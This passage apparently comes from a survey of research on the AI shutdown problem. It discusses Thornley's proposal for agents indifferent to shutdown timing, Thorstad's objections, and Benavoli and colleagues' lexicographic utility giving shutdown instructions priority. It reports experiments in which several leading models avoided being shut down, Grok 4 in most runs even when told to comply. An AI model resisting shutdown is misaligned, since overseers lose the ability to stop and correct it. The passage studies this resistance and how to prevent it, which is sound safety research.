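In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the training makes agents much less capable, because a longer run often lets an agent do more good. In one of the language model's prompts, the short run offers a coin worth 2 and the long run a coin worth 4. An agent that always presses the button gets 4, while one that chooses at random averages 3. Both have a usefulness of 1, because that measure takes the run's length as given. If the second coin were worth 400, the agents would average 400 and 201.

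Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley answers that deployed agents will pursue their goals as if they couldn't affect when they shut down, rather than choosing at random how long to run. This would avoid the losses from random choice, but not all the losses Thorstad has in mind. The agent would still decline to make a small sacrifice to avoid an accidental shutdown in the middle of useful work.

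Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they end up in jail, they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley considers a similar case and replies that the reasoning fails only because the person prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. His agent has no such preference between a short life and a long one. This reply answers the charge of faulty reasoning, but not the complaint that users may want the agent to value a longer run.

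Thorstad also questions how much the proposal is needed. Under an earlier theorem of Thornley's, agents that prefer to keep running will try to prevent shutdown, but the theorem leaves out how an agent might respond to a request. A dog may prefer to eat something it has found and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes could take a request to shut down as evidence that continuing would be harmful, much like the robot in the assistance game. Thornley intends his proposal for agents that do not care enough about those wishes, so the disagreement is partly about how likely such agents are.

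The experiments Thorstad reviews don't settle this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a series of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would trigger shutdown. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When told to comply, GPT-5 and o3 almost always did, but Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 72% of the time. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen.

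### Giving the shutdown instruction priority

Benavoli and colleagues want a robot to comply both when a person tells it to shut down and when the person tells it to keep running. They also want preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about the task, so the robot's utility is the sum of a value for shutting down or staying on and a value for the task. They prove that the robot can comply with both instructions only if the value of shutting down depends on which instruction the person gave.

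Following instructions about shutdown is hard to learn from preference data. If the data don't record the instruction, the robot learns whichever answer was more common, and so will tend either to resist shutdown or to cause it. Designers could instead add a fixed bonus for complying, but it must outweigh anything the robot could gain on the task. For a choice among the six options under u1, where utilities run from −2 to 12, the bonus must be more than 14. For ten such tasks, it must be more than 140. An infinite bonus would be large enough for any number of tasks, but every complying act would then have infinite utility, so the robot could not choose between them.

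Their solution is a lexicographic utility, which works like alphabetical order. The robot first compares options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers how well they do the task only to break ties. No gain on the task can outweigh compliance, but the robot still prefers better work when options comply equally. Such preferences are called non-Archimedean and violate the usual continuity axiom. They can be complete, so this solution does not depend on incomparability as Thornley's proposal does, though the two can be combined.

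Strict priority works poorly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts "do not kill" first and so refuses to drive, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects. In their model, the robot also directly controls whether it complies. If it could only influence the probability of compliance, and ranked options by that probability first, it would give up any amount of useful work to raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.91%.

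The model also takes the person's instruction as given, so it doesn't cover a robot that acts earlier to keep the person from giving it. Thornley's proposal does cover this case if the agent must give something up to prevent the instruction, because it would be doing so to make a later shutdown more likely.
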